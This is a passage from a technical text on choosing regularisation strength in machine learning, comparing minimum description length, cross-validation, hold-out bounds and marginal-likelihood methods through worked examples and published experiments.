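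Some parts of the construction are less strange than they look. Any language with 400-bit descriptions can describe 2^400 classifiers, and 400 bits is only 50 bytes. Grünwald and Langford point out that when the classifiers have no natural grouping, the recommended codeword lengths under MDL grow as slowly as possible, as they do here. The classifiers could be stock pickers, one of whom is better than the rest. If there are enough of them, one of the others will have the best past record by luck.

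The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. In the construction, each new poor classifier has an independent chance of matching the hard examples. Real classifiers from one family, such as decision trees that differ in a single split, make mostly the same mistakes, so a long list of them provides far fewer independent chances. If the set has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how many labellings a set of classifiers can produce), the problem disappears for large samples. For a finite set of n classifiers, Grünwald and Langford's analysis implies that Bayesian inference does worse than the square-root rule while the sample size m is below log₂ n. With 2^400 classifiers, that means samples of fewer than 400 examples. The problem can persist in larger samples, since about 2^400 classifiers were enough to mislead MDL at m = 1,000 in the example with μ = 0.1.

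Particular codes can also do much better than the worst case. Zhu and Srebro cite a 2023 result by Manoj and Srebro for the code that describes a classifier by its shortest computer program. Even as λ approaches zero, where the learner chooses the shortest program that fits every training label exactly, the limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(μ)). This bound is 0.28 when the best error μ is 0.10, whereas the worst case over all codes is 1.

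How much of B's advantage over A is real then depends on how many rules of about B's length the learner effectively compared, and how independent their mistakes were. If B was one of a few dozen similar candidates, its 30 fewer errors probably mostly reflect a real advantage. If B was the best of 2^120 unrelated rules, a good part of the difference may be luck, and plain MDL's 3-bit preference for B is weak evidence that B has lower error on new data.

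## Tuning the strength by cross-validation

The theory describes how λ should grow with the sample size but allows a wide range of values at any particular size. Cross-validation chooses λ by trying several values and measuring how well each resulting model predicts examples left out of its training data.

### The procedure

1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone until the last step.
2. Choose a grid of values for λ.
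3. Split the remaining examples at random into K parts of equal size, called folds.
4. For each λ and each fold, fit the model on the other K − 1 folds and compute its average loss on the fold left out.
5. Average the K losses for each λ, and choose the λ with the lowest average.
6. Refit the model with that λ on all K folds together.
7. Compute the refitted model's loss on the test set, once.

The grid of λ values should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because doubling λ matters about as much at 0.5 as at 50. With thirty values spaced this way from 0.1 to 1,000, each is about 1.37 times the one before. Adding λ = 1 to the grid includes plain MDL in the comparison.

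Five or ten folds are common. With ten, each fit uses 90% of the examples, so its error is usually slightly higher than that of the final model. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K = m, which nearly removes this bias but needs m fits for each λ. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, quote a formula for the variance of the score in linear regression. Only a small part of that variance depends on K. Compared with leave-one-out, that part is 2.75 times as large for two folds, 1.29 times for five and 1.12 times for ten, so using more than ten folds reduces the variance little. They also describe a 1992 experiment by Breiman and Spector in which leave-one-out gave the best estimate of each model's error but ten folds picked better models. Accurate error estimates don't guarantee the best choice, because choosing well depends on ranking the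 close competitors correctly.

The loss in step 4 can differ from the loss that the fit minimises. For example, someone can fit a screening model by log-loss and then choose the λ that gives the lowest weighted sum of missed illnesses and false alarms.

In step 5, some people use the one-standard-error rule instead. They estimate the standard error of the lowest average, usually as the standard deviation of its K fold losses divided by √K, and take the largest λ whose average is within one standard error of the lowest. The rule favours the simpler model when the candidates' scores are too close to tell apart. It is only a rule of thumb, partly because the K training sets overlap, which makes the fold losses correlated. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of the cross-validation average is unbiased for every distribution, and Arlot and Celisse warn that ignoring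 the correlation can make the estimated variance far too small.

The refit in step 6 uses more examples than each trial fit, so it matters whether the loss is summed or averaged, as *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out. With ten folds, the refit has 10/9 as many examples. Raising λ in proportion to √m, instead of keeping it fixed, then makes it only 5% larger, which is less than one step of the grid. After a single split in half, it would be 41% larger.

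### A shortcut for ridge regression

For ridge regression, leave-one-out takes only one fit per weight. Let ŷᵢ be the prediction for example i from the fit to all m examples, and let hᵢ be the example's leverage, the amount by which ŷᵢ rises when yᵢ rises by one. With ridge weight w and a matrix X that has one row of inputs per example, the leverages are the diagonal entries of X(XᵀX + wI)⁻¹Xᵀ. The leave-one-out score is

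(1/m) · Σ [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)]²

To see why, let ỹ be the prediction for example i from the fit that leaves it out. Adding example i back with the label ỹ would not change that fit, because the fit already has zero error there. Changing the label from ỹ to yᵢ then moves the prediction by hᵢ(yᵢ − ỹ), so ŷᵢ = ỹ + hᵢ(yᵢ − ỹ). Rearranging gives yᵢ − ỹ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ).

We fit a model with one coefficient and no intercept to four examples with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and labels −2.5, −3.5, −0.5 and 6.5. As in the earlier ridge example, the squared inputs sum to 20 and least squares gives a coefficient of 1.5. The ridge coefficient is 30/(20 + w), and the leverage of an example with input x is x²/(20 + w).

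| Weight w | Coefficient | Training error | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 4.00 | 8.67 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.03 | 8.40 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 4.19 | 8.07 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5.25 | 8.65 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 8.05 | 10.90 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 11.81 | 13.38 |

At w = 3, the full fit predicts 3.91 for the last example, an error of 2.59. Its leverage is 9/23, so the leave-one-out error is 2.59/0.609 = 4.25. Refitting without that example gives a coefficient of 0.75 and a prediction of 2.25, so the error is again 4.25.

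Training error is always lowest at the smallest weight, while leave-one-out cross-validation selects w = 3. But four examples contain very little information about the right weight. The standard error of the best leave-one-out score is about 3.4, so the one-standard-error rule would select w = 30.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each leverage with the average leverage, and here it also picks w = 3. Arlot and Celisse list exact formulas of this kind for several other estimators, including smoothing splines, but most models have none.

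### How mistakes show

If the lowest score falls at either end of the grid, a value outside the grid may well be better, and the learner should extend the grid unless the score has levelled off. Once λ is large enough to remove every variable, raising it further changes nothing.

Leakage means that information from the left-out examples has reached the fit. Suppose the labels of 100 examples and the values of their 10,000 binary features are all set by coin tosses. The best feature will match about 69 of the labels by luck. If someone picks that feature using all 100 labels and then cross-validates the rule "predict the feature's value", the estimated error is about 31%, although the rule is wrong half the time on new data. Repeating the search inside each training set would give an estimate near 50%. Any step that uses the labels should be repeated in this way. A test error far above the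 cross-validation error is a typical sign of leakage, but the gap may not appear if the test labels leaked too.

Dependence between examples has a similar effect. If a hospital has several scans of each patient and splits them at random, a model can do well by recognising patients, so all of a patient's scans should go into the same fold. In time series, neighbouring observations resemble each other. Hart and Wehrly proved in 1986 that cross-validation chooses too little smoothing in kernel regression when errors are positively correlated. The usual remedy is to drop training observations within some distance of each validation point. For a series whose behaviour changes over time, Arlot and Celisse consider training on an early stretch and scoring on a later one the only reasonable general approach.

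The winning score tends to underestimate the final error because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If 30 unrelated classifiers all had a true error of 0.10, the best of them on 200 validation examples would have a validation error of about 0.057 on average. Neighbouring values of λ give similar models, so the bias along a grid is smaller, but not zero. Without a separate test set, one can treat steps 2 to 6 as a single learning method and cross-validate all of it, which Stone in 1974 called "double cross".

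### What cross-validation adds

Unlike MDL, cross-validation does not require a coding scheme. It scores each fit with whatever loss will be used to evaluate the learner, and the penalty can be in any units.

Cross-validation also corrects a penalty with the wrong scale. If an inefficient code doubles every classifier's length, plain MDL penalises complexity twice as heavily as intended, whereas cross-validation can halve λ and recover the classifiers it would have selected without the doubling. It cannot correct a penalty that ranks the models in the wrong order, because changing λ never reverses that order.

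### The hold-out guarantee

The theory is simplest for the hold-out method, which uses a single split. Suppose that the learner has N fitted classifiers and n independent validation examples that played no part in the fitting. Let e(h) be a classifier's error on new data and v(h) its error on the validation examples. As in the Occam bound, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the risk of a misleading error rate. The chance that v(h) misses e(h) by more than ε for any of the N classifiers is at most 2N · exp(−2nε²), where the factor of 2 covers misses in both directions. Setting this equal to δ gives

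ε = √[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)]

If no classifier misses by more than ε, then the chosen classifier ĥ and the best candidate h* satisfy

e(ĥ) ≤ v(ĥ) + ε ≤ v(h*) + ε ≤ e(h*) + 2ε

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest validation error. With 30 candidates, 2,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, ε is 0.042, so the chosen fit's zero-one error is within about 0.084 of the best candidate's. A hundred times as many candidates would raise this bound only to 0.108.

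Unlike in the Occam bound, the code only has to identify one of the 30 candidates, which takes about 5 bits even if describing the classifier itself would take thousands. If the grid includes λ = 1, which is plain MDL, the guarantee also implies that the chosen classifier is at most 0.084 worse than the one plain MDL selects from the same training data. This holds for misspecified models too, including on the data sources where plain MDL never converges to the best classifier.

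The guarantee allows for the worst case and is usually pessimistic. Suppose classifiers A and B had errors of 0.10 and 0.07 on new data. They could disagree on at most 17% of examples, so with 2,000 validation examples the difference between their validation errors would have a standard error of at most 0.0092. The true difference of 0.03 is more than three times as large, so the hold-out method would almost certainly pick B. The guarantee for two candidates is too loose to show this, because its value of 0.066 is larger than the true difference.

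The guarantee applies to the fits on the training part, not to the final refit on all the data, although the refit is usually better. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) proved a similar result for choosing among models of increasing complexity in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. They could not extend it to several folds, where the validation sets are no longer independent of all the fits.

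### What it costs

Examples held out for validation can't be used for training. Kearns and colleagues compare the hold-out method on m examples with any other selection method on (1 − γ)m examples, where γ is the fraction held out. The hold-out method's error is higher by at most a term of order √(ln(m/δ)/(γm)). If error falls smoothly as the training set grows, holding out a tenth of the examples does little harm. The comparison is much less reassuring when a learner needs nearly all m examples to predict better than chance. A larger γ shrinks the extra term but leaves less training data. Kearns studies how to balance the two in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*.

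Computing time grows with the number of fits. Trying thirty values of λ with ten folds takes 300 fits plus the final one, and double cross-validation with ten outer folds takes about ten times as many. In *Differential Description Length for Hyperparameter Selection in Supervised Learning*, Abolfazli, Høst-Madsen and Zhang cite this computing time as a reason to tune by a code length instead.

Because the split is random, two people with the same data can choose different values of λ. Repeating the procedure over several splits reduces this variance. Cross-validation over a grid of λ can select only models that minimise the penalised sum for some λ, and the best model may not be among them.

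### Theory for tuned penalties

Standard formulas for the uncertainty of an estimate treat λ as fixed, although tuning makes it depend on the data. Dæhlen, Hjort and Haff (2026), in *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters*, derive large-sample theory that includes this extra randomness. For smooth losses, they prove that the tuned estimator converges to a well-defined value and that its error is approximately normal after suitable scaling. They also give estimators of its variance to replace the standard formulas.

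Other results compare the tuned penalty with an oracle, the choice that someone who knew the true distribution would make. *Upgrading survival models with CARE* (2025) shows that, for a kernel-based model of survival times, the cross-validated penalty reaches the oracle's rate of convergence, up to a constant factor and an added term of at most √((log n)/n), where n is the sample size. The theorem requires conditions on the range of the grid, so it gives no guarantee when the grid covers the wrong range of penalties.

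*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) bases its guarantees on stability, meaning that a fit changes little when one example changes. For stable methods, the fits in different folds are nearly the same, so the average over the folds can be a reliable estimate even though the fits share training data.

### Predicting well and finding the true model

A λ that predicts well may not identify the relevant variables. Arlot and Celisse discuss several results on this distinction. In 1977 Stone gave examples in which leave-one-out does not converge on the better of two good estimators, however much data there is. In 1993 Shao proved that leave-one-out is inconsistent for choosing variables in linear regression. With enough data it includes every relevant variable, but the probability that it also includes irrelevant ones does not go to zero.

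Leave-one-out cross-validation can select irrelevant variables even in large samples because it penalises extra parameters lightly. In large samples, it acts like the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds one nat, or 1.44 bits, to the log-loss for each parameter. Fitting an irrelevant variable lowers the log-loss by half the square of a standard normal variable, in nats. This reduction exceeds one nat with a probability of 16%, however large the sample. The MDL penalty of (k/2) log₂ m, for k parameters and m examples, adds about 5 bits per parameter when m is 1,000. This lowers the probability to 0.9%, and the penalty keeps rising with m.

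Cross-validation can match MDL's heavier penalty by training on less data. If it averages over all splits with t training examples out of m, it penalises each parameter by about (1 + m/t)/2 nats. Matching MDL's 5 bits (3.5 nats) per parameter at m = 1,000 would require training on about 170 examples and validating on the other 830. Shao proved that this kind of cross-validation finds the true variables if t grows without bound while t/m goes to zero. Such a split is poor for estimating how well the final model will predict.

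Yang proved in 2005 that no regression method can both be certain to find the true model in the limit and have the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. Arlot and Celisse place most MDL-based procedures among those built to identify the true model. *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (Grünwald, 2000), however, describes the goal as finding a simple model with a reasonable fit rather than finding a true one. Anyone who tunes a lasso by cross-validation should expect it to keep some irrelevant variables.

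### An experiment with interval functions

Kearns and colleagues compared MDL, a Vapnik-style penalty and the hold-out method on a problem where they could compute every error exactly. Inputs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true function divided this range into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, and noise flipped each training label with a fixed probability. The candidates were functions whose label changes d times. For every d, an algorithm found the function with the fewest training errors, so the methods differed only in how they chose d.

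With ê(d) as the lowest training error at d changes, the MDL rule minimised

H(ê(d)) + H(d/m)

where H is the binary entropy. The second term is approximately the number of bits per label needed to say where among the m inputs the changes occur. The Vapnik-style rule minimised

ê(d) + (d/m) · [1 + √(1 + ê(d) · m/d)]

Kearns and colleagues dropped a logarithmic factor from Vapnik's original penalty because the factor made the rule uncompetitive. For the hold-out method, they trained on 90% of the examples and scored on the other 10%. They averaged each result over ten trials and measured error against the noise-free function.

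With 20% noise, MDL had the lowest error up to slightly under 1,000 examples. The Vapnik-style rule was best from there to about 2,500, while MDL's error stayed near 0.20. Above that, all three methods had similar error. The hold-out method stayed fairly close to the better of the two penalties, though it was not the best at any sample size, and it clearly beat each penalty where that penalty did badly.

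MDL's error stopped falling because MDL chose functions that fitted every noisy label. Such a function needs about 0.32m + 36 changes at this noise rate. The table shows the MDL rule applied to such a function and to the true function, assuming the true function gets 20% of the training labels wrong.

| Examples | Changes needed to fit every label | Bits per label, fitting every label | Bits per label, true function |
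|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 356 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 2,000 | 676 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 1,316 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

MDL selects the true function only once there are enough labels to offset the description length of its 100 changes. More noise increases the number needed. At 40% noise, MDL had not recovered by 15,000 examples, and the same calculation puts the switch to the true function at roughly 36,000. The model is well specified because the noise rate is the same everywhere, so the delay reflects slow convergence at λ = 1 rather than inconsistency.

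Changing the constant multiplier did not help. Halving the Vapnik-style penalty lowered the error in small samples but led to overfitting in larger ones. Raising MDL's λ to 1.25 made it choose a constant function until m was close to 2,000.

At 1,000 examples, cross-validating λ could not have found a function of the right complexity, because no λ would have selected one. Fitting every label takes 356 changes, and each extra pair of changes corrects at least one more label. A function with 100 changes therefore makes at least 128 errors, and its objective is at least 0.55 + 0.47λ bits per label. The objective is at most 1 bit per label for a constant function and 0.94λ for the function that fits every label. For the function with 100 changes to have the lowest objective, λ would have to be both below 0.96 and above 1.17. The hold-out method avoided the problem because it chose d directly.

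Kearns and colleagues also proved a general limit on rules that depend only on ê(d) and d/m. For any sample size, there are two problems such that every rule of this kind does badly on at least one, while the hold-out method does well on both. In one problem, the training error falls steadily even though the best function is constant. In the other, the training error barely falls until d reaches m/2, where the true function appears. They acknowledge that the second problem uses parity functions, whose learning curves may not be typical.

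The limit does not apply to penalties computed from the data. Arlot and Celisse report that Bartlett and colleagues repeated the interval experiment in 2002 with such penalties, including one based on how well the functions can fit random labels. These penalties usually did much better than hold-out, whose choices varied more.

### Was the code at fault?

Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (1999), in *Finding Cutpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences*, replied that Kearns and colleagues had used an inefficient code, and repeated the comparison with a revised MDL rule and a minimum message length (MML) method. As Grünwald and Langford explain the objection, the original code ignored the precision of the parameters, placing every change of label exactly between two neighbouring examples even when the data could not locate the change that well.

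A rough calculation suggests that storing the positions of the changes less precisely would save many bits when the labels are noisy. At 40% noise, moving a change by one example adds 0.2 errors on average, which adds 0.12 bits of corrections. Rounding each change to the nearest of a set of positions about 49 examples apart would save 5.6 bits of description and add 1.4 bits of corrections, a net saving of 4.2 bits per change, or about 420 bits for 100 changes. With 15,000 examples, the total description length was about 450 bits greater for the true function than for the one that fits every label, so coarser positions would close most of the gap.

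Grünwald and Langford report that MML with the new code apparently behaves quite well on this problem. *An Optimal Approach to Mining Boolean Functions from Noisy Data* (2003) reports that MML did better than the Vapnik-style rule, MDL and cross-validation across various noise levels. Kearns and colleagues had noted that other codes might perform better, and thought "MDL-inspired" a more accurate name for their rule. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence against MDL in general, but it shows how much a fixed λ = 1 depends on an efficient code. The hold-out method came close to the better penalty without using a code.

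## Tuning the strength by code length

MDL can also choose λ from the data without setting any examples aside. Each value of λ gives a different code for the labels. The learner computes how many bits each code needs for the training labels, adds the bits needed to specify λ to the receiver, and picks the λ with the smallest total.

### Why the penalised loss cannot choose λ

The simpler method of minimising the penalised loss over both λ and the models always selects λ = 0, which is ERM without a penalty. The penalty is never negative, so lowering λ never raises the objective of any model.

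λ · L(h) needs a correction before it can be treated as the length of a codeword. Suppose four models have codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so that their Kraft sum, Σ 2^(−length), is exactly 1. With λ = 0.5 the lengths become 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 bits, and the sum rises to 1.91. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the sum, 0.94 bits, to each length brings the sum back to 1. At λ = 0 every length is 0 bits, the sum is 4, and the correction of 2 bits gives a uniform code. The correction is the same for all four models but changes with λ, so it can't be dropped when λ is chosen by code length.

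For real-valued coefficients, normalised maximum likelihood with a luckiness function makes the same kind of correction. Its length is

(lowest penalised log-loss at strength λ) + log Z(λ)

where Z(λ) adds up, over all possible data sets, the best penalised fit to each. As Miyaguchi and Yamanishi (2018), in *High-dimensional Penalty Selection via Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain, Z(λ) measures how much the penalised fit would overfit random data. With a weak penalty, nearly every data set has a model that fits it well, so Z(λ) is large.

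The four examples from the leave-one-out calculation show the effect. Their squared inputs sum to 20, and the model has one coefficient b. If the noise variance σ² is known, the code length for ridge weight w is, in nats and apart from a constant,

min over b of [Σ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + w·b²] / (2σ²) + ½ ln(1 + 20/w)

The table gives both terms in bits for σ² = 4.

| Weight w | Penalised loss | Normaliser | Total |
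|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.01 | 3.04 | 6.05 |
| 1 | 3.27 | 2.20 | 5.47 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 1.47 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 5.59 | 0.79 | 6.38 |
| 30 | 7.75 | 0.37 | 8.12 |
| 100 | 9.65 | 0.13 | 9.78 |

The penalised loss alone is lowest at the smallest weight in any grid. The total code length is lowest at w = 3, and leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same weight. But the total at w = 1 is only 0.05 bits higher, so these data barely distinguish the two.

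For ridge regression with a known noise variance, this total also equals the length of a Bayesian mixture code whose prior gives each coefficient a variance of σ²/w. The probability this mixture assigns to the data is the marginal likelihood, and choosing w to maximise it is called empirical Bayes.

If the weight is not restricted to a grid, its best value in this example is σ²/(2.25 − σ²/20), where 2.25 is the square of the least-squares coefficient. This gives 0.45 for σ² = 1, 1.95 for σ² = 4 and 11.0 for σ² = 16. The learner therefore has to know the noise variance or estimate it along with w. A wrong assumption about the noise can lead to a poor choice of weight, whereas cross-validation does not require a value for σ².

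Encoding a single regularisation strength λ from a grid of thirty values takes 4.9 bits whichever value is used, so this code length does not affect the choice of λ. The code length matters when there are many strengths. For example, encoding a separate strength for each of 50 coefficients from a grid of twenty values takes 216 bits.

Tuning λ by code length does not fix plain MDL's failures on misspecified sets of classifiers. The sender now states λ, the model and the corrections, which is still a two-part message, only longer. In Zhu and Srebro's example, if the grid includes λ = 1, the poor classifier that fits the sample by luck still has a shorter total message than the good one, because stating λ adds only a few bits.

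### Coding the labels one at a time

The marginal likelihood can also be computed as a series of predictions. By the chain rule of probability,

P(y₁, …, yₘ) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum of log-losses, one for each label, where each prediction uses only the labels before it. A code built this way is called a prequential code. The sender and the receiver start with the same predictor. The sender encodes the first label, the receiver decodes it, and both refit the predictor on that label before moving to the next. The sender never has to send any coefficients, because the receiver can repeat every fit.

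This example uses the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the mixture code with a uniform prior on the probability of a 1. After i labels, of which k are ones, the code predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(i + 2). The last column gives each label's log-loss in leave-one-out cross-validation, where the other five labels are the training data.

| Label | Earlier labels | Probability given to the label | Prequential, bits | Leave-one-out, bits |
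|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 0 | one 0 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 1 | two 0s | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| 0 | two 0s, one 1 | 3/5 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0 | three 0s, one 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0 | four 0s, one 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Total | | 1/42 | 5.39 | 5.23 |

The prediction rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary example of each label to the data. The learner can tune the strength by changing the number of imaginary examples per label, a, which makes the prediction (k + a)/(i + 2a). The prequential code takes 6.97 bits with a = 0.1, 5.39 with a = 1 and 5.73 with a = 10, so a = 1 gives the shortest code. Leave-one-out gives 7.41, 5.23 and 5.50 bits, which is also lowest at a = 1. With a = 0, the code would fail at the third label because it would assign zero probability to a 1 after two 0s.

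Encoding these labels with the best single probability, 1/6, would take 3.90 bits if the receiver already knew that probability. The remaining 1.49 bits are the code's regret. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes this regret as a complexity penalty that plays the role of the model's codeword in a two-part code.

Any predictor that gives every possible label a positive probability can replace the Bayesian average. For example, the learner can refit a ridge regression after each label and predict from the new coefficients. The total code length of this plug-in predictor usually depends on the order of the examples, whereas the Bayesian total for independent examples is the same in every order. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, 2026) avoids the dependence on order by tuning ridge-type models with a leave-one-out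 version of the prequential score.

A prequential code needs up to m fits for each λ. In linear regression, these fits take little computation because each new example requires only a small update. For models that are slower to fit, the learner can divide the data into blocks and refit only after each block. This still gives a valid code, although the predictions within a block come from a slightly outdated fit.

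### Cross-validation at every training size

Cross-validation and the prequential code both fit a model on some examples and score its predictions on others, scoring each example once. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90% of the examples for every prediction, while the prequential code starts with no training data and ends with all but one example. The prequential code predicts each label using only earlier labels, so a receiver can decode the message. A leave-one-out score is not the length of any such message, because the receiver would need all the other labels before decoding the first.

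Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, found an exact relation between the two. Let CV(p) be the average log-loss per held-out label when p of the m labels are left out, averaged over every possible choice of those p labels. If the predictions are Bayesian, then

−log P(y₁, …, yₘ) = CV(1) + CV(2) + … + CV(m)

The proof averages the prequential sum over all orders of the data. The sum is the same in every order, and the term for the prediction made from m − p labels averages to CV(p).

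For the six labels above, leaving out 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 labels gives average losses of 1.000, 0.918, 0.874, 0.863, 0.865 and 0.872 bits. These add up to 5.39 bits, the length of the prequential code. Computing this sum directly would require scoring 63 held-out sets, but the mixture code gives the same total from one integral.

The identity also shows that the marginal likelihood includes predictions made with little or no training data, which ordinary cross-validation leaves out. CV(m) uses no training data and depends only on the prior. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

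They demonstrate the consequence by comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic on 100 examples from a straight line with noise variance 1. The table gives code lengths in nats for two prior standard deviations on the non-intercept coefficients. In the last row, the first 10% of the examples serve only as training data, and the score is rescaled to 100 examples.

| Prior and score | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
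|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, all predictions | 158.8 | 156.3 | 157.8 |
| Standard deviation 100, all predictions | 158.8 | 160.8 | 166.9 |
| Standard deviation 100, first 10% not scored | 153.8 | 150.9 | 152.3 |

With the wide prior, the constant has the higher marginal likelihood, although the true function is a line. Making a prior a hundred times wider adds about ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the code length for each coefficient, and the table shows increases of 4.5 for the constant and 9.1 for the line. The fitted line hardly changes, because a hundred examples outweigh either prior. Fong and Holmes therefore recommend scoring predictions only after training on an initial part of the data, such as the first 10% or 50%.

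### When the marginal likelihood misranks models

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the problem goes beyond badly chosen priors. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were before any training, but error on new data depends on the model's predictions after training. A model that starts badly and learns quickly can therefore have a low marginal likelihood and still be the best predictor.

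Their clearest example uses sums of sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a function with nine frequencies and compared a model with all nine to a model with only the first three. The larger model predicted better once it had seen about 50 points. But the log marginal likelihood, where higher is better, was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one. On average, the ranking did not switch until there were 297 points, so from about 50 to 296 points the marginal likelihood favoured the worse predictor.

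Scoring only the predictions made after the first 85 points reversed the ranking: the larger model scored 28.9 and the smaller 11.5. Lotfi and colleagues call this score the conditional marginal likelihood. Changing the prior also helped. When it favoured smaller coefficients for higher frequencies, as in the true function, the nine-frequency model did well at both small and large sample sizes. The result in the first example was therefore partly due to an inefficient code.

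The same bias affects the tuning of regularisation strength. In Gaussian process regression, the length-scale controls how smooth the fitted function is. Over 100 simulated data sets, the length-scales chosen by marginal likelihood were too large on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, so the fitted functions were too smooth. The bias faded as the number of points grew.

Tuning can also overfit the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood. The network fitted the training points but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. A full description length would guard against this because it also counts the bits needed to encode the network's weights, which the receiver needs in order to use the tuned prior. The marginal likelihood omits those bits.

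Lotfi and colleagues, however, describe the marginal likelihood as the standard way to tune Gaussian process kernels, where it works much better than cross-validation. A learner can differentiate it with respect to the hyperparameters, and so tune many of them at once without a grid search.

Leaving out early predictions has a price too. Averaging cross-validation's penalty per parameter, (1 + m/t)/2 nats with t training examples, over all t from a starting fraction α of the data up to m gives

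½ · [1 + ln(1/α)/(1 − α)] nats

The penalty is 1.8 nats if scoring starts after 10% of the data and 1.2 nats if it starts halfway, compared with 1 nat for leave-one-out and about 3.5 nats for the full code with 1,000 examples. Only the full code's penalty keeps growing with the number of examples, m. Skipping a fixed fraction of the predictions gives a score closer to error on new data, but loses MDL's protection against irrelevant variables in large samples.

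### Ridge regression with MDL-COMP

Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, tested code length against cross-validation in ridge regression. Their criterion, Prac-MDL-COMP, selects the weight w that minimises

(1/m) · { [Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + w · Σ bⱼ²] / (2σ²) + ½ Σ ln(1 + ρⱼ/w) }

where the ρⱼ are the non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. With one input this is the formula behind the table of ridge weights, divided by m. Apart from that factor and a constant, it is minus the log marginal likelihood. The criticism of early predictions therefore applies to it as well.

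Theory gives a reason to expect Prac-MDL-COMP to predict well when the linear model is true. Dwivedi and colleagues prove that if each direction has its own weight and the true coefficients are known, the weights with the shortest expected code length also minimise the expected squared error at the training inputs. Prac-MDL-COMP replaces the unknown coefficients with fitted ones and uses a single weight for all directions.

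In simulations with 100 examples, noise variance 1 and between 10 and 1,000 variables, Prac-MDL-COMP had nearly the same test error as leave-one-out cross-validation. The results on real data were more varied:

- On 19 tabular data sets with about 19 variables on average, they tried ten weights from 0.001 to 1,000 and repeatedly reduced the number of training examples. Prac-MDL-COMP tended to beat cross-validation when examples were scarcest relative to variables. With more data the two were about equal.
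- In a brain-imaging data set, they predicted the responses of 50 small regions of the visual cortex to film clips, with 1,280 variables and 7,200 training time points. Cross-validation was slightly better for most regions, but Prac-MDL-COMP won by a substantial margin in many of the others.

The advantage in small samples probably arises because every example contributes to both the fit and the score, while a cross-validation score from a few examples is very noisy. The prior also adds information, which helps if the coefficients are of similar size.

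For each weight, Prac-MDL-COMP needs one fit and one set of eigenvalues, while K-fold cross-validation needs K fits. It saves little over leave-one-out, which also needs only one fit when the shortcut for ridge regression is used. The Bayesian method in *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (Tew, Boley and Schmidt, 2023) saves time by updating the weight and the coefficients in turn, so it does not need a grid. The paper reports estimates as good as those from leave-one-out, and better ones when the inputs are mostly zeros. It also reports that the leave-one-out score can have several local minima, some of them bad, while the Bayesian objective has a single peak in large enough samples.

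### Counting only the later predictions

Differential description length excludes the early predictions from the score. In *Differential Description Length for Hyperparameter Selection in Machine Learning*, Abolfazli, Høst-Madsen and Zhang (2019) subtract the code length of the first t labels from that of all m labels, then divide by m − t. The result estimates log-loss on new data, which a full code length does not.

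The estimate can depend heavily on the order of the data. In the six-label sequence, the last three predictions average only 0.60 bits because the single 1 came early. The average over all orders is 0.87 bits.

For a model with a separate label probability for each of K possible inputs, Abolfazli and colleagues calculated the best fraction to skip. It shrinks to zero as the data grow, but increases with the square of K. The exact fraction matters little. With ten inputs, the mean squared error of the estimate was close to its minimum for fractions from about 0.1 to 0.7.

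The regression experiment fitted polynomials of degree up to 20 to 500 noisy points on the curve sin(3x) and tuned the weight of a squared penalty. Differential description length, skipping the first half of the predictions, picked the best weight in nearly half of the trials and did better than both a 25% hold-out set and a Bayesian method. The hold-out method's final model used only 75% of the data, without a refit, so part of its disadvantage comes from having less training data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how differential description length compares with ten-fold cross-validation with a refit. When the task was to choose the polynomial's degree without a penalty, differential description length again did better than hold-out and also beat the (k/2) log m formula, but differential description length and hold-out both occasionally made very large errors.

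The second experiment tuned weight decay in a small neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each of the 50 trials used a random fifth of the 25,000 training reviews. In most trials, choosing the weight decay by differential description length did better than choosing it with a 20% hold-out set.

It also took more computation. After training on all the data for 50 epochs (passes through the data), they trained for another 50 on the first 80%, starting from the existing weights. Then they added the rest in five blocks and retrained briefly after each. They used a high learning rate in the second stage to make the network forget the last 20%. If any trace of those labels remained, the score would be affected by leakage, as in a badly run cross-validation.

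### A separate weight for every coefficient

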